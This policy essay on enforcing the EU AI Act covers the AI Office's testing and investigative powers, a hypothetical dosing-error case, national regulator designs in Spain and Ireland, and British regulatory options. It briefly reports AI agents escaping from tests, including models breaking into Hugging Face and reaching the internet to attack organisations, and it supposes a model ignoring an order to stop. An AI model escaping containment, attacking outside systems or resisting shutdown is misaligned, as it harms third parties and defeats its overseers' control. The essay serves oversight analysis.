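The omnibus postponed many of the rules that national authorities will enforce, partly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Requirements for high-risk uses, including some in education, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The Commission's powers over models started on schedule. This is some evidence that one office is quicker to set up than 27 national systems, although the Commission also had fewer companies to prepare for.

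### A wrong dose in Dublin

Suppose an Irish company sells hospitals a device that uses another company's general-purpose model to calculate drug doses from patients' records. A Dublin hospital finds that the device sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms.

Ireland's medical device regulator, the Health Products Regulatory Authority, would handle the case. For now it would rely mainly on medical device law, since the AI Act's requirements for such products don't start until 2028. It could make the company correct the device or stop selling it, but it has no power over the model's developer.

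The regulator would first need to know whether the error came from the device or the model. The AI Act requires model developers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, whereas the American FDA has only asked whether developers might supply such details voluntarily. If the Irish regulator couldn't explain the error from the documentation, it could ask the AI Office to request more on its behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Article 75 of the Act gives the office 30 days to supply information that a national authority needs to finish investigating a high-risk system. The Irish regulator probably couldn't rely on that deadline before 2028, because the rules that make a medical device "high-risk" won't apply until then.

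The AI Office could test the model and look for the same error in products elsewhere in the EU, but it might not be able to order a repair. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, roughly one from a highly capable model that could spread widely through the EU. Dosing errors in hundreds of hospitals might qualify, but an error in one device in one hospital probably wouldn't. The Irish regulator might then have to ban the device while the model's developer did nothing.

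The procedure would be different if the doctors had asked the developer's own chatbot about doses. If the chatbot wasn't a medical device, the AI Office alone would supervise it under the Act. An Irish authority that suspected a violation could send a reasoned request through the country's contact point, and the office would have up to four months to say whether it would act. The hospital could stop using the chatbot immediately, but hospitals in other countries might not hear about the problem during those months.

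The amended law also has a gap in how it shares incident reports. When a company reports a serious incident with a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises, the office must tell the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If a developer's representative were in Ireland and the injured patient were in Portugal, the office would have to inform Ireland, but the amendment wouldn't explicitly require it to inform Portugal. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the office to also tell the country where the harm occurred.

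### The AI Office's powers and staff

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to its AI Act help site, the Commission can request information, demand access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and plans to use these powers if those aren't enough.

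*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how the European Commission can test AI models. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, and can require logging to be switched off so that the developer can't watch the tests. It can appoint outside experts after checking their links to developers over at least the previous 12 months. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

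These powers are much stronger than those the US government's testers had in 2026, when they depended on voluntary agreements. Unlike Anthropic's draft bill for the United States, the EU rules don't require a judge to approve an emergency order first.

The office may have too few people to use these powers fully. In 2025 the Commission said it had more than 125 staff, but some of them promote AI research and adoption instead of supervising developers. A report by the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staffing and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The report recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The omnibus gave the office more systems to supervise and promised it "adequate resources", but set no number. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules for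 AI systems, but only after it has caught them.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. In some requests, the office asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

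Later requests concerned AI agents that had escaped from tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called a meeting of the Act's scientific panel on 9 October, and the AI Office then questioned both companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In early November the office asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

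Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents is still useful because it gives the office grounds to ask why a report was late or missing, but it can't replace monitoring inside the companies.

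The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. If the courts disagreed, the AI Office might have no power over an unreleased model even after it had caused damage. Even under the Commission's reading, officials couldn't watch a company's internal use of a model before something went wrong, which is a main reason Wills favours continuous supervision.

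According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, the Commission was planning by early December to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far sent the two companies only requests for information. An investigation could cause friction with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American businesses.

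Three nonprofits want the office to go further. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. That seems reasonable, since a company that doesn't know what its agents did can't report it accurately.

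Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents also make it harder to divide work between the AI Office and national authorities. They think the Act tacitly assumes that people can tell where an AI system begins and ends, and that its risks stay fairly stable after release. An agent might book a patient's scan, pay the clinic and edit the medical record in one session. If the payment went wrong because the agent had misread the record, the health and financial regulators might both need the developer's logs to work out which of them should handle the case.

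### One agency in Spain and many in Ireland

The EU AI Act lets each country decide how to organise its national authorities. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, advised the Irish government on the choice. They thought a central authority would build up expertise and give companies one place to go, while a distributed system might have better access to sector knowledge but be harder to coordinate. They named Spain as a country with a single AI regulator.

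Spain created its Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence in 2023, before the EU passed the AI Act. But under a draft law that the Spanish government approved in March 2025, the agency would mostly supervise AI systems not assigned to other regulators. The Bank of Spain would oversee credit scoring, the data protection agency would oversee some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices would stay with their current regulators.

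Ireland began with its existing regulators. Lewis and colleagues list the Health and Safety Authority for lifts, the communications regulator for radio equipment and the Irish Aviation Authority for aircraft. The entry for motorcycles was still "under consideration". In September 2025 the government named 15 authorities and announced a central AI office, due to open by August 2026. The office would coordinate the authorities, give them access to shared technical experts and be the country's contact point for the EU.

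A faulty dosing device would therefore probably go to a health regulator in both Spain and Ireland. The two designs differ more for uses that no older regulator covers, such as software that marks exams. Spain's agency would supervise these by default, while Ireland has to decide which of its authorities supervises each use. Ireland's central office could help an authority that has no AI specialists, which would be cheaper than hiring specialists for all 15 authorities.

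### Military uses outside the Act

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts AI systems for solely military, defence or national security purposes, because member states are responsible for national security. The Act still covers a system that also has civilian uses, but not the armed forces' own use of it.

This exclusion leaves any check on military systems to each country. If a defence ministry found that a model sometimes ignored an order to stop, the Act wouldn't require it to tell the AI Office, even if hospitals used the same model. The Commission also has no equivalent of the NSA, so its testers would depend on member states to learn whether the flaw-finder had found something new.

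The Act does help with the criminal gang's attack on a hospital. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which could then ask other developers whether the gang's trick worked on their models. No American agency had a clear duty to do this in 2026.

### Britain's existing regulators

British governments have preferred to regulate AI where people use it. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the government proposed in 2022 that existing regulators follow common principles, focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and prefer guidance to new legal duties. The five principles the government published in 2023 cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. They aren't legally binding, so regulators can enforce them only through their existing powers.

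The government had recognised the drawbacks in its 2021 AI strategy, warning of inconsistent rules across sectors and overlapping responsibilities. The regulators for communications, competition, data protection and financial conduct could already discuss such problems through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in 2020. They share good practice there and try to avoid duplicating work, but the forum can't overrule any of them.

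The regulator for medicines and medical devices isn't a member of the forum. It could have acted against the device if the dosing error had appeared in a London hospital. But Britain has no equivalent of the AI Office to demand documents from the model's developer, and the forum has no duty to find out whether banks were using the same faulty model.

China's ministries coordinate by issuing rules together. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services came from seven bodies, including the ministries for industry, public security and education, with the Cyberspace Administration of China first among them. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies start from one text instead of seven, but each ministry enforces it in its own field and may enforce it differently. The Cyberspace Administration also controls online content,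 so the same system covers both safety and political censorship.

### Whether Britain needs a frontier regulator

Companies deal with Britain's AI Security Institute voluntarily, yet it obtained access that the EU lacked. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that by May 2026 the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos, while the Commission had met the company four or five times without getting access. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model.

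This episode supports the idea that companies cooperate more freely with testers who can't punish them. The evidence is limited, because the Commission couldn't yet enforce its right to access, and Anthropic may have cooperated with the institute because it trusted its expertise. A company can also withdraw voluntary access when it has something to hide.

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. It had not delivered them when *From Turing to Tomorrow* appeared in 2025, and Parliament had still passed no such law by late 2026. Alex Sobel's bill aims to ban superintelligence rather than supervise existing developers.

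*From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, working from broad principles instead of detailed rules. Existing regulators would keep overseeing how AI is used. The new regulator could address dangers that arise before anyone uses a model, and it could adapt principles faster than a list of required tests. The institute would stay separate from the regulator so that companies keep cooperating with it.

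Separating the regulator from the institute could be hard. If the institute passed everything it learned to the regulator, companies would have the same reason to withhold information as if the two were one body. If it passed on nothing, the regulator would need its own testers and might miss a danger the institute already knew about. Both would also hire from the same small group of experts.

A British regulator would have less influence over companies than the AI Office has. *From Turing to Tomorrow* acknowledges that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets and the United States' direct influence over the AI industry. A developer that disliked a British rule could delay releasing its model in Britain without losing much, and British hospitals would lose a tool for finding flaws. The regulator could reduce that risk by accepting the AI Office's test results where they covered what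 it needed to know.

A law could also limit what the institute had to pass on to the regulator. It could require the institute to report any serious danger immediately, but bar the regulator from using routine test results to fine a company that had shared them voluntarily. Companies would still have some reason to hide their worst results, so the regulator would need its own power to demand access.
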